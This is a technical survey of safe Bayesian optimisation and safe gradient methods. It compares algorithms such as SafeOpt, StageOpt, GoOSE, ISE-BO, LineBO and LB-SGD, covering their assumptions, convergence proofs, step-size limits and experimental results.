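The experiment used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, on a 50 × 50 grid over the unit square. Each function had 100 random safe points, each used as a separate seed set. The estimate of the Lipschitz constant L came from the slopes of several functions drawn from the same process. Each run lasted 100 iterations, so each safe method made a million queries in total.

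SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely sampled a value below the threshold, whereas GP-UCB took a number of unsafe samples. On average, SafeOpt came closer than Safe-UCB to the best value in the reachable set. Safe-UCB sometimes failed to expand the safe set from boundary points with values just above the threshold, and got stuck at a local optimum.

The table of bounds above shows how this happens. Safe-UCB would query x = 0, which has the highest upper bound, 1.1. The true value at 0 is at least 0.9, so the upper bound there can never fall below 0.9 as long as the bounds are valid. The upper bound at 0.4 is only 0.7, so Safe-UCB would not query that point, even if a much higher peak lies beyond 0.6. SafeOpt measures 0.4 because the result might certify more points as safe, even if the value at 0.4 is poor.

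The test shows that expanders are useful, but it was an easy test of safety because Sui and colleagues, to check the theory, drew the functions from the same Gaussian process that the algorithms used as their model. An engineer with a real machine can't be sure that the kernel or L is correct.

### Doing without the Lipschitz constant

Stenger and colleagues note that an upper bound on L is not easy to determine in practice. The Gaussian process already contains assumptions about how quickly the function varies, so the learner can instead test whether the lower bound μ(x) − βs(x) is at least zero.

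Sui and colleagues suggest accepting a point if it passes either the direct test or the Lipschitz test, since neither always certifies more points. In the earlier example of one measurement with value 1, the direct test with a multiplier of 2 certified points up to a distance of 0.46. The lower bound at the measured point was 0.79, so the Lipschitz test certifies points up to a distance of 0.40 if L = 2 and 0.79 if L = 1.

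The combined rule still has a convergence theorem, but its bound is weaker because it uses the total number of candidates instead of |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. The direct test can certify points that the Lipschitz test would never reach. The reachable safe set therefore limits only what a learner can certify from L alone, and a learner with a good model can sometimes certify more.

In the drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L because it would have been one more number to tune. To check whether a certified point x is an expander without L, their algorithm adds an imaginary noise-free measurement at x with the value u(x) and recomputes the model. It then counts the uncertified points that would now pass the direct test, and x is an expander if there are any.

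Recomputing the model for every certified point is slow. The algorithm needs only the most uncertain point, so it checks only candidates more uncertain than every potential maximiser. It starts with the most uncertain candidate and stops at the first expander it finds. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of expander in mobile networks, where the learner may have to try settings with poorer coverage to find out what else is safe.

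Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) prove that the variant keeps every query safe as long as its bounds hold, but they say it is difficult to prove that it explores the whole reachable set. The proof for SafeOpt uses L to derive a lower bound at the neighbouring point x′ from a narrow interval at z. Without L, the lower bound at x′ depends on the kernel and all the data. The variant also uses each round's intervals without intersecting them with those from earlier rounds, so a point can lose its certificate after a new measurement.

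*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps an exploration guarantee by using the RKHS norm bound B to limit how fast the function changes. For the squared exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ and height 1, a norm of at most B makes L = B/ℓ a valid Lipschitz constant. With B = 2 and ℓ = 0.5, L is 4. The user then has to supply only B, not both B and L, but B is no easier to know than L. The guarantee that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds also requires that the confidence multiplier does not grow too fast, which the paper does not prove.

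### Safe regions that the learner cannot reach

A safe point with too little slack blocks a Lipschitz certificate, just as an unsafe input does. If q(y) < ε at a safe point y, then q(x) − ε < q(x) − q(y) ≤ L‖x − y‖, so the certified radius around x always ends before y.

Suppose that in the line example the slack dips to 0.05 just beyond 0.90 and then rises to 3. Every input on the line is safe, but a learner with ε = 0.1 never gets past the dip. With ε = 0.04 it could, although the factor 1/ε² in the theorem would be about six times as large. If q dips to −0.05 instead, no choice of ε will get the learner across. With two or more input variables, the learner may go around an obstacle, so only a strip that completely separates the regions will stop it.

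*BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with the variant that has no Lipschitz constant. The paper aims to suppress pressure pulsations in gas-turbine combustors, and first tests the algorithm on invented functions of one input. When the safe inputs formed a single region, the algorithm started near a local optimum and reached the area around the global optimum after about 20 iterations. A second test used a constraint that split the safe inputs into two regions, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, with the best input at 14. From the same start, the algorithm found the best point of the first region but never reached the second region. By the paper's formula, with the sign changed so that higher is better, the objective is about −101 at the best point of the first region and 156 at the best point of the second.

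*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) explains why certificates from a Gaussian process also stay local. Far from all measurements, the prediction returns to the model's starting assumption, typically a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound there is −2, so the input fails the test even if it is safe. A theorem in the paper limits how far from the data the learner can certify a point. With ten measurements, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a kernel length-scale of about 0.126, the learner can't certify any point more than 0.56 from its data. In the paper's example, the second safe region is more than 0.7 away.

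That distance grows slowly with the number of measurements. The same calculation for 100 measurements gives about 0.72, so in a longer run the theorem may no longer rule out the second region. But the theorem describes the learner's best case. Li and colleagues found that the actual certified region was smaller and hardly changed as they added data.

The user's choice of safety threshold can determine whether the safe regions are connected. In one test in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, three of the four local optima lay in one connected safe region with the threshold at the 65th percentile, but all four were in separate regions at the 75th. A modified version of Safe-UCB found the global optimum only with the lower threshold, although it made nearly the same number of unsafe evaluations in both cases. With a different set of starting points, no algorithm left its starting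 region, whatever the threshold.

The simplest remedy is to supply a seed point in every region, but this requires knowing where the regions are. Li and colleagues instead use data from a related task, such as a simulation in which unsafe trials do no harm. A joint model of both tasks can then certify points in a distant region before the learner has measured anything there. The certificate is only as reliable as the model's estimate of how closely the two tasks are related. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot try uncertified settings and switches to a safe backup controller if the robot's state comes too close to danger during the trial. This requires a system that an operator can monitor and rescue while the trial is running.

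## Which safe point should be tried next?

SafeOpt queries the potential maximiser or expander with the widest interval. It therefore learns about the whole edge of the certified safe set, including stretches where no good solution can lie. The number of wasted queries grows quickly with the number of inputs. A certified set made of a block of grid points, 50 on each side, has 2 edge points with one input, 196 with two and 14,408 with three.

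A second problem is that SafeOpt finds its expanders by checking the candidates on a grid one by one, and a grid with 50 values for each of six inputs has 15.6 billion candidates. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt-type algorithms impractical for more than about three inputs.

The learner can use a different selection rule without losing the proof of safety. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the proof requires only that every query is a certified point. The alternatives to SafeOpt differ in how fast they find a good solution, and in whether anyone has proved that they find one.

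### Exploring first and optimising afterwards

StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), splits the run into two stages. In the first stage, it ignores the objective and queries the expander with the widest interval for a safety function. This stage ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if no expander has an interval wider than ε. In the second stage, it queries the certified point with the highest upper bound on f. Safe-UCB got stuck using this rule, but StageOpt applies it only after the safe set has grown.

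Separate stages help when f and q have different units. The version of SafeOpt with several constraints directly compares the widths of the intervals for f and q. If a reactor's yield is uncertain by 50 kilograms and the gap to its temperature limit by 2 degrees, SafeOpt chooses queries to learn about the yield, even if the temperature gap determines whether the safe set can grow. StageOpt never compares the two widths. It also allows f and q to be measured separately, so a clinical trial could begin by asking patients only about comfort. The second stage can use any standard optimiser, including one that learns from a patient's preference between two treatments.

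StageOpt needs the same assumptions as SafeOpt. Its theorems bound the number of queries needed to certify the reachable safe set and then to approach the best value in it. But StageOpt explores all of the reachable set before it looks for the maximum, so it doesn't reduce the number of queries wasted at the edge.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) also uses two phases. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, first makes T′ random queries inside the seed set. It then queries the point with the highest upper bound on f among points whose lower bound on q is at least zero.

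Queries inside the seed set can certify distant points if the constraint function q is simple. A quadratic function of two inputs has six coefficients, and six suitably placed seed points determine them. The learner then knows q everywhere, even beyond an unsafe gap that would stop SafeOpt. A linear constraint on d inputs without a constant term needs only d such points. For the squared exponential kernel, the required number grows like (d + ln(T/ε))^d, where T is the number of rounds, so few real seed sets will be large enough.

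With high probability, and for large enough T, the regret is at most

ΔT′ + β√(CγT), with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²),

where Δ is a bound on the difference between any two values of f. The first term is the cost of the exploration phase. The second grows more slowly than T if γ grows slowly enough, so the average loss per round goes to zero. Amani and colleagues call this the first such regret bound for the problem. The comparison is with the best input anywhere that has a slack of at least ε, whether or not a SafeOpt-type learner could reach it. In return, the theorem assumes a sufficiently varied seed set, and that f and q really are draws from the Gaussian processes in the model.

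The prescribed exploration phase can be very long. With the settings used in the paper's tests (σ = 0.1, ε = 0.01, 100 candidates, 500 rounds and a failure probability of 1%), the formula for T′ gives more than 70,000 rounds. The researchers instead ended the phase in their tests when the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest.

A comparison of SGP-UCB, StageOpt and SafeOpt used 30 random problems with two inputs. SGP-UCB had lower regret than the other two methods when the seed set was large, but did poorly when it was small. StageOpt did well with seed sets of intermediate size. The choice of benchmark favours SGP-UCB because StageOpt and SafeOpt may be unable to reach the best point. Without an exploration phase, regret grew almost linearly in every setting.

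### Expanding only towards a proposed point

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, address the waste directly. Their method, GoOSE (short for goal-oriented safe exploration), is an add-on to an ordinary optimiser that has no safety rule. It works as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes a point from the optimistic safe set. This set contains every point that the learner could eventually certify if q were as high as its upper bounds allow.
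2. If the point is already certified, the learner measures f there.
3. If it is not, the learner measures q at certified points that could help to certify it. This continues until the point is certified or drops out of the optimistic set, in which case the optimiser proposes another.

In step 3, the learner ranks the uncertified points by how useful they are for reaching the proposal, for example by their distance from it. Its target is the highest-ranked point that a single query might certify. It then queries the most uncertain of the safe points where a query could certify this target. Suppose the certified set runs from −1 to 1. If the optimiser proposes 1.6, the learner measures near 1 rather than near −1. If the optimiser proposes 0.3, which is already certified, the learner doesn't explore the edges.

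GoOSE also applies the Lipschitz certificate repeatedly within a round. If the lower bound at each point in a chain is high enough to certify the next, GoOSE adds the whole chain to the safe region at once. An algorithm that takes one certification step per round would need as many rounds as the chain has links.

The limit on the number of safety measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, because in the worst case the optimiser needs safety information about every part of the edge of the safe set. Apart from these measurements, the optimiser eventually makes the same choices as if it had known the safe set from the beginning, so an optimiser whose average regret goes to zero keeps this property.

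Turchetta and colleagues combined GoOSE with GP-UCB and tested it on 40 random functions of one input and 10 functions of two. Its average regret fell faster than that of SafeOpt or StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two inputs, as one would expect because the safe region has a larger edge, although ten functions is a small sample. They also simulated a rover looking for a safe route across real Martian terrain. Over 64 start and goal pairs, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30% of the measurements that an algorithm exploring in all directions needed.

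### Choosing the query that reveals most about safety

An expander with a wide interval is only a rough guide to what the learner wants to know, which is whether points outside the certified set are safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measure this directly. Let p(z) be the model's probability that a point z is unsafe. The uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

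H(z) = −p(z) ln p(z) − (1 − p(z)) ln(1 − p(z)).

This is highest, at ln 2 or about 0.69, when safe and unsafe are equally likely, and zero when the answer is certain. The information that a query at x gives about z is the expected fall in this entropy,

I(x; z) = H(z) − E[H(z) after measuring q at x],

where the expectation E is over the possible results of the measurement. The method, called ISE, searches over all certified points x and all points z for the pair with the largest I(x; z), and queries that x.

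The exact expectation has no simple formula, so the method replaces the entropy with a close approximation,

H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−μ(z)² / (π ln 2 · s(z)²)).

For a target z whose predicted mean is zero, the expected entropy after the query is then

ln 2 · √[(σ² + (1 − ρ²)s(x)²) / (σ² + (1 − 0.08ρ²)s(x)²)],

where ρ is the correlation between q(x) and q(z) in the model. The table applies this formula to three possible queries and one such target.

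| Possible query | Predicted standard deviation | Correlation with the target | Noise standard deviation | Information about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

If all three are expanders, SafeOpt would pick B, which has the widest interval but reveals little about the target. It would also treat A and C as equally useful, although a measurement at C is much noisier. ISE picks A. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, and it doesn't need a grid because x and z can vary continuously. But choosing each point requires searching over twice as many variables as there are inputs.

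The 2022 paper proves that if the certified set stops growing, the model's uncertainty inside it goes to zero. The learner therefore cannot neglect a part of the set that could have led to further growth, but the paper does not prove that the set grows as far as it should.

#### Why the search needs two terms

ISE is designed to find safe points, not the maximum of f. Used alone, it samples near the edge of the safe set until the set can't grow, then continues there until the uncertainty is very low before sampling the interior. If f and q are different functions, the rule doesn't favour points where f is high.

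*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a term from max-value entropy search (MES), a standard method that measures how much a query would reveal about the highest value of f. MES alone also stalls. Suppose f rises towards the left edge of the certified set, while the best safe point lies beyond the right edge. MES queries the left side, where the maximum of the current set probably is. A measurement at the right edge would reveal almost nothing about that maximum, so MES does not query there and the set does not grow to the right.

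The combined method, ISE-BO, computes both terms for every certified point and queries the point where the larger of the two is highest. The learner can compare the terms because both are amounts of information, although Bottero and colleagues say the comparison works best when f and q have the same scale. In their example run, the method alternates between expanding the set and narrowing down the maximum.

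The 2026 paper also has a stronger convergence result. It defines the reachable safe set without a Lipschitz constant. A point can be certified in one step if it would be certified under every Gaussian-process model that has valid bounds and an uncertainty of at most ε over the current set. Bottero and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of candidates, a version of ISE-BO certifies the whole reachable set and estimates the value of its best point to any chosen accuracy.

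However, the number of queries in the proof is far too large to be useful. If predicted means can be as large as 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula requires more than 10²⁰ queries to bring the variance throughout the set down to 0.01. This is because a point whose predicted mean is ten standard deviations above the limit is almost certainly safe, so ISE's entropy measure assigns almost no value to measuring there.

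#### What the tests show

The first tests used 50 pairs of random functions of two inputs, with 100 queries per run. ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well. MES restricted to the certified set did about as well as they did when f and q were the same function, because the edge of the set was then often a promising place to look for the maximum. It did very poorly when f and q were different. Unrestricted MES violated the constraint hundreds of times as often as ISE-BO.

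ISE-BO had a clearer advantage on two harder problems. In the first, the best point lay beyond a stretch where the slack was close to zero. SafeOpt took longer to cross this stretch if its Lipschitz constant was set too low or too high, whereas ISE-BO doesn't need one. In the second, tested with four and six inputs, one half of the domain was noisier. ISE-BO certified points further from the start than methods that used only predicted uncertainty, and so found higher values. On a simulated pendulum with two controller settings, ISE-BO and SafeOpt were again about equal. The improvement in sample efficiency thus comes mainly from problems where the noise is uneven or the Lipschitz constant is hard to choose.

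### Learning about every point that could still be the best

ISE can use queries on a point z that may be safe but can't be the best. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating safe search as a case of a more general problem. In that problem, the goal is to learn a function's values at one set of points, the targets, while measuring it only at another set, the accessible points.

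In safe optimisation, the accessible points are the certified ones. A point is a target if it might be safe and might be the best, meaning that its upper bound on q is at least zero and its upper bound on f is at least the highest lower bound on f among certified points. Some targets lie inside the certified set and some outside, so a single rule can both expand the set and search for the maximum. The paper studies two such rules. ITL chooses the query that gives the most information about the values at all targets jointly, and VTL chooses the one that most reduces the sum of their variances.

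The convergence proof depends on how much a learner can find out about a point it may not measure. Let η(x)² be the variance that would remain at x if the learner knew the function perfectly at every accessible point. In the earlier example with a single measured input and length-scale 1, the standard deviation at a distance of 1 was 0.80. Repeating the measurement can't reduce it below 0.795. The theorem shows that after n queries the variance at every target satisfies

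s(x)² ≤ η(x)² + Cγ/√n,

where γ now limits only the information about the targets that is available from the accessible points, and C is a constant. For common kernels, the second term goes to zero, so the learner eventually knows almost as much about each target as its restricted access allows.

SafeOpt's proof needed the Lipschitz constant L to certify points outside the current safe set. Hübotter and colleagues instead bound the uncertainty at those points directly. They prove that the learner comes within any chosen ε of the best value in the largest reachable safe set. Their result extends to continuous domains, while the convergence proof for ISE-BO covers only a finite number of candidates.

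The bound on the variance also assumes that measurements have diminishing returns. For ITL, this holds exactly if every accessible point is also a target. That condition often fails in safe optimisation, because the targets leave out safe points that are known to be poor. The paper discusses weaker versions of the assumption for such cases.

On two synthetic problems and a simulated drone task, ITL and VTL did as well as or better than ISE and SafeOpt, even when SafeOpt knew the true Lipschitz constants. VTL did slightly better than ITL, probably because certification depends on the variance at individual points. The comparison used the 2022 version of ISE, which has no term for the maximum, so it does not show that ITL or VTL is better than ISE-BO.

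### Searching when there are many inputs

A small number of moving candidates can replace a grid. In a particle swarm, each candidate moves towards the best positions that it and the others have found so far. The moves take place in the model, so they use no queries. Duivenvoorden and colleagues used such swarms in 2017 for a continuous approximation to SafeOpt. A query found in this way is safe if it passes the usual test on the lower bound, but Bottero and colleagues note that the method is not guaranteed to explore the reachable set.

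LineBO, introduced in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019), instead searches along one line at a time. It draws a line in a random direction through the best point so far, searches it by Bayesian optimisation, and draws the next line through the best point it finds. The safe version runs SafeOpt on each line. A grid of 1,000 points is enough for each search, whether there are 2 inputs or 40. One Gaussian process models the whole domain, so measurements on earlier lines also help on later ones. The method was developed to tune a free-electron laser, with up to 40 settings and measurements that take less than a second.

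One of LineBO's two convergence results holds from any starting point. After K lines, the gap to the global optimum shrinks like K^(−2/(m−1)), down to the accuracy of the individual searches, where m is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which f actually varies. LineBO does not need m as an input. Halving the gap takes twice as many lines if m = 3, 32 times as many if m = 11, and about 740,000 times as many if m = 40.

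Progress is much faster near a maximum where f is smooth and strongly concave. The squared slope along a random direction averages 1/d of the total squared slope, so each line closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap on average. With 40 inputs, this bound gives 28 lines to halve the gap if the curvature is the same in all directions, and 277 if it varies by a factor of ten.

These results are for LineBO without a safety constraint. The global convergence result relies on a random line passing close to the optimum, but SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe stretch of that line. The safe version therefore keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee on every line, but not, in general, the global result.

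LoS-GP-UCB, from Fiedler and colleagues, needs no grid because it uses a simpler certified set. If the noise never exceeds E, a measurement y of q certifies every point within (y − E)/L of the measured point. The certified set is then a collection of balls. The learner searches each ball separately for the highest upper bound on f, using a standard gradient-based method from several starting points.

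The Gaussian process is not used for certification here. If L and E are correct, every query is certain to be safe, even if the kernel is wrong, and the user can adjust the confidence multiplier freely to improve the search. But there is no proof that the method explores enough, and it uses the same selection rule that can leave Safe-UCB stuck. Fiedler and colleagues did not find this to be a serious problem in tests on 100 random functions of one input, where the method did better than a version of SafeOpt with rigorous bounds. On functions of two, six and ten inputs, they compared it only with random search, which is a weak baseline.

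### How the rules compare

None of these papers tests all the rules on the same problems, and many of the tests use functions drawn from the learner's own model. The last column of the table is therefore inferred partly from how each rule works. Every method except LoS-GP-UCB needs valid Gaussian-process bounds to be safe.

| Method | Further assumptions or inputs | Proof of convergence | Best suited to |
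|---|---|---|---|
| StageOpt | Lipschitz constant | Yes, to the best reachable value | Objective and constraint with different units or separate measurements |
| SGP-UCB | Large, varied seed set; functions drawn from the model | Yes, with a regret bound | Linear or polynomial constraints and long runs |
| GoOSE | Lipschitz constant; a ranking of points to certify | Yes, if the optimiser has one | Large safe sets where only a small part is promising |
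| ISE-BO | Similar scales for f and q | Yes, for finitely many candidates | Uneven noise, or no reliable Lipschitz constant |
| ITL and VTL | Diminishing returns from measurements | Yes, also for continuous inputs | Problems where many safe points are clearly poor |
| Particle swarms | None | No | More inputs than a grid allows |
| Safe LineBO | None | Only without the safety constraint | Dozens of inputs and fast measurements |
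| LoS-GP-UCB | Lipschitz constant and noise limit, but no RKHS norm bound | No | Up to about ten inputs, when L is easier to justify than a kernel |

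## How large a step can a gradient method safely take?

Safe-set methods such as SafeOpt keep a map of every input they have certified, which takes a great deal of computation when there are many inputs. A gradient method stores only its current iterate, measures the slack and the slopes there, and moves a short distance in a direction that improves the objective. To stay safe, it has to certify only that move and the few queries around the iterate. Each update takes the same computing time throughout the run, whereas the standard calculation for a Gaussian process takes eight times as long when the data double.

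In return, the learner gives up the search for the best point in the whole reachable set and looks for a local solution. At a maximum inside the safe region, the slope of f is zero. At a maximum on the boundary it need not be, but every direction that increases f must lead out of the region. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions cover both cases. With constraints q₁, …, q_m, a safe point x is an ε-approximate KKT point if there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, called multipliers, such that

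‖∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇qᵢ(x)‖ ≤ ε, and λᵢqᵢ(x) ≤ ε for every i.

The first condition means that the slopes of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, almost cancel the slope of f. The second means that only constraints with little slack may have large multipliers. For example, let f(x) = x and q(x) = 1 − x². At x = 1, the slopes are 1 and −2, so λ = 0.5 makes them cancel exactly. At x = 0, the slope of q is zero, so no multiplier can cancel the slope of f and the learner should keep moving. If f and q are concave, an exact KKT point is a global maximum. Otherwise it may be only a local maximum.

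### Two limits on the step

Under a common rule, one step may use at most half of the slack α at the current iterate. Any fixed fraction below one would also work, because the slack then stays positive however many steps the learner takes.

If q has Lipschitz constant L, a step of length s leaves a slack of at least α − Ls. This is at least α/2 if

s ≤ α/(2L).

The smoothness constant M gives a second limit. Let θ be the slope of q along the step, which is negative if the step heads towards the boundary. The slack after the step is at least α + θs − (M/2)s². Setting this equal to α/2 and solving for s gives the longest permitted step,

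s = α / (√(θ² + αM) − θ).

Usmanova and colleagues use a simpler and slightly shorter limit,

s ≤ α / (2|θ| + √(αM)).

The table compares these limits for q(x) = 1 − x² on the interval from −1 to 1, where L and M are both 2.

| Iterate | Slack | Lipschitz limit | Simplified smoothness limit | Exact smoothness limit, outwards | Exact smoothness limit, inwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
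| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.233 | 0.291 | 1.291 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0475 | 0.045 | 0.051 | 1.851 |

From x = 0, the simplified smoothness limit is almost three times the Lipschitz limit, and the step leaves a slack of exactly 0.5. At x = 0.9 the advantage disappears, because q is almost as steep there as anywhere in the region, so L is close to the local slope.

This comparison favours the Lipschitz limit because it assumes that the learner knows L = 2. With L = 20, the constant for the wider interval from −10 to 10, the Lipschitz limit at 0.9 falls to 0.00475, while the smoothness limit stays at 0.045.

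The last column shows that the simplified limit excludes some safe steps. Because it uses |θ|, it restricts steps towards the centre as much as steps towards the boundary. From 0.9, the learner could safely jump to −0.951, on the other side of the region, but the simplified limit allows it to move inwards by only 0.045.

### LB-SGD: climbing a barrier with safe steps

A step limit keeps the learner safe but does not tell it where to go. If it simply followed the slope of f towards the boundary, its slack could halve at every step, and it would soon be making tiny moves far from the best point. LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), the method of Usmanova and colleagues, therefore climbs a modified objective,

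B(x) = f(x) + η Σ ln qᵢ(x),

where η is a small positive weight. As in interior-point methods, the barrier term turns the learner back before it reaches the boundary. The slope of B is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) + η Σ ∇qᵢ(x)/qᵢ(x).

For f(x) = x and q(x) = 1 − x², the maximum of B is at x = 0.905 if η = 0.1 and at x = 0.990 if η = 0.01, so the barrier lowers the final value of f by about η in this example. More generally, any point where ∇B has length at most η is an η-approximate KKT point, with multipliers λᵢ = η/qᵢ(x).

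Each iteration has five steps:

1. Measure f and every constraint n times at the iterate x, and once at each of n nearby points x + νu, where each u is a random direction of length 1.
2. Estimate each gradient by averaging (d/ν)(F(x + νu) − F(x))u, where F is the measured value. The subtraction removes most of the scatter that affects one-point estimates.
3. Compute a lower bound on each slack, which is the mean measurement minus (σ/√n)√ln(1/δ), and an upper bound on each |θ|.
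4. Combine the estimates into g, an estimate of ∇B.
5. Move along g. The step length is the smallest of the simplified smoothness limits for the constraints, calculated with the bounds from step 3, and ‖g‖/M_B.

Here M_B limits how fast the slope of B can change near the iterate. Its formula is

M_B = M_f + 10η Σ Mᵢ/αᵢ + 8η Σ θᵢ²/αᵢ²,

where M_f is the smoothness constant of f. This second limit prevents the learner from overshooting the maximum of B. It is often the shorter of the two. In the example with η = 0.1 and no noise, the first three steps from x = 0 have lengths 0.5, 0.21 and 0.07, and M_B determines all three.

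#### Why every query is safe

If the iterate is safe and the bounds on slack and slope hold, the next iterate keeps at least half the slack, so it is safe too. Since δ is each check's share of the permitted failure probability, the whole sequence is safe with at least the intended probability. The proof does not require g to be accurate, because the step limit holds even if a poor estimate of the slope of f sends the learner in the wrong direction.

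The nearby queries need their own limit. Their directions are random, so the learner has to allow for the steepest one:

ν ≤ α / (2‖∇q(x)‖ + √(αM)).

Before its first query away from the iterate, the learner has no estimate of ∇q, so it needs an upper bound such as L on the gradient's norm. Usmanova and colleagues assume that both L and M are known. They draw u from a sphere rather than a Gaussian distribution because a Gaussian draw can put the query arbitrarily far from the iterate.

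Convergence also requires that the iterate does not drift too close to the boundary, where the permitted steps vanish. The proof assumes that near the boundary there is always a direction that increases every small slack at once, each at a rate of at least l. The slack then never falls below cη, where

c = ½ (l / (4L(2m + 1)))^m.

In the best case, l = L, this gives c = 0.042 for one constraint but only 3 × 10⁻⁹ for five. These values are very pessimistic, because the maximum of B usually lies much further inside, but the number of measurements the proof requires still depends on c.

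#### Why a small slack magnifies noise

The gradient of the barrier involves dividing by the measured slack. Suppose η = 0.01, the slope of q is −2 and a typical measurement error is 0.01. At a slack of 0.5, the barrier term is −0.04, and the error changes it by only 0.0008. At a slack of 0.02, the true term is −1, but the learner calculates −2 if it measures 0.01 and −0.67 if it measures 0.03.

The average of −2 and −0.67 is −1.33, so the errors do not cancel out, and the noise pushes the learner away from the boundary too strongly. The term becomes very large when a measured slack is close to zero and changes sign when the slack is negative. The practical version of LB-SGD therefore replaces measured slacks below a small threshold with the threshold.

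For small errors, the error in the barrier term is roughly ηLσ/α², where α is the slack. If the slack halves, the learner has to reduce σ to a quarter to keep this error constant, which takes sixteen times as many measurements. The slack at the solution is roughly proportional to η, so the number of measurements per iteration grows like 1/η⁴. This growth is the main reason the method's total query bound for non-convex problems is as high as d²/ε⁷.

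### How LB-SGD compares with Bayesian optimisation

Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and with the safe version of LineBO, which searches along one line at a time. For problems with three or four inputs, they replaced SafeOpt with its particle-swarm version. The first problem had a quadratic objective with its best safe point in the corner of a box. The second was the Rosenbrock function, a standard non-convex test with a curved ridge, restricted to the overlap of two balls. The third had a Gaussian peak outside the safe region, and on it they tested only LineBO and LB-SGD. They averaged each result over ten runs.

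| Problem | Inputs | SafeOpt, seconds | LineBO, seconds | LB-SGD, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in a box | 2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic in a box | 4 | 213 | 41 | 0.8 |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 27 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 63 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Gaussian peak | 2 | – | 13 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian peak | 10 | – | 298 | 2.2 |
| Gaussian peak | 20 | – | 1,038 | 2.7 |

The difference in computing time is very large, but it matters only when queries are fast. If each query is a ten-minute experiment, three extra minutes of calculation over the whole run are negligible, and the number of queries matters more. With four inputs, LB-SGD needed fewer queries than both SafeOpt and LineBO on the box problem. On the Rosenbrock problem, it did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO.

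LineBO performed poorly on the Gaussian problem because the best safe point was on the boundary. If the iterate is on a flat part of the boundary and f increases fastest in a direction 6 degrees from straight out, only about one random line in thirty contains a safe direction that improves f. This angle shrinks to zero as the iterate approaches the solution. When Usmanova and colleagues enlarged the safe region so that the peak lay inside it, LineBO was very efficient again.

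The box problem favoured LB-SGD because its noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001. The learner took about d/2 measurements per step, and this number did not increase as η fell, so the 1/η⁴ growth in the theory did not occur. The paper also plots average constraint values instead of counting unsafe queries, so a rare violation could go unnoticed.

### Lowering a multiplier instead of dividing by the slack

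Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, avoid the small denominator. Their learner maximises

f(x) + λq(x),

which multiplies the slack by λ instead of dividing by it. The multiplier λ acts as a price for using up slack. If λ = 0, the learner maximises f alone and probably ends up outside the safe region. If λ is large, the maximum lies well inside.

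Let x_λ be the point that maximises this sum. With one constraint, and with f and q concave, x_λ is safe exactly when λ is at least some critical value λ*, and x_λ* is the solution. The learner can therefore start with a large λ and lower it, as long as λ stays at or above λ*. With several constraints there are several multipliers, and the set of safe combinations is more complicated.

For example, let f(x) = −(x − 2)² and q(x) = 1 − x². Then x_λ = 2/(1 + λ). Setting λ = 4 gives x = 0.4, and λ = 1.5 gives x = 0.8. The critical value, λ = 1, gives the best safe point, x = 1. Setting λ = 0.9 would give x ≈ 1.05, which is unsafe.

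The starting price must be at least

λ = (max f − f(x₀)) / q(x₀),

where x₀ is the safe starting point, so the learner needs an upper bound on f. Any method that never lowers f(x) + λq(x) is then safe. To reach an unsafe point from x₀, it would have to give up more than λq(x₀) in the second term, and f can't rise by enough to make up for that. In the example with x₀ = 0, f can rise by at most 4 and the slack is 1, so the starting price is 4.

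The learner then repeats three steps:

1. Measure q at the current point and subtract an allowance for noise to get a lower bound on the slack, α.
2. Lower λ by μα/(8L²), where μ is the minimum curvature of f.
3. Maximise f(x) + λq(x) for the new price, without leaving the ball of radius α/L around the current point.

The Lipschitz argument certifies the whole ball, so the intermediate points in step 3 are safe too. Step 2 keeps the new target inside the ball. When λ changes by one unit, x_λ moves by at most 2L/μ and its slack changes by at most 2L²/μ. Reducing λ by μα/(8L²) therefore moves the target by at most a quarter of the ball's radius and uses at most a quarter of the slack, so λ cannot pass λ*.

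The learner needs the curvature μ because, without it, a tiny change in price could move the maximum across the whole region. If f is concave but not curved enough, the learner subtracts a small multiple of ‖x − x₀‖² from f. For non-concave problems, it solves a sequence of concave approximations, each centred on the previous solution.

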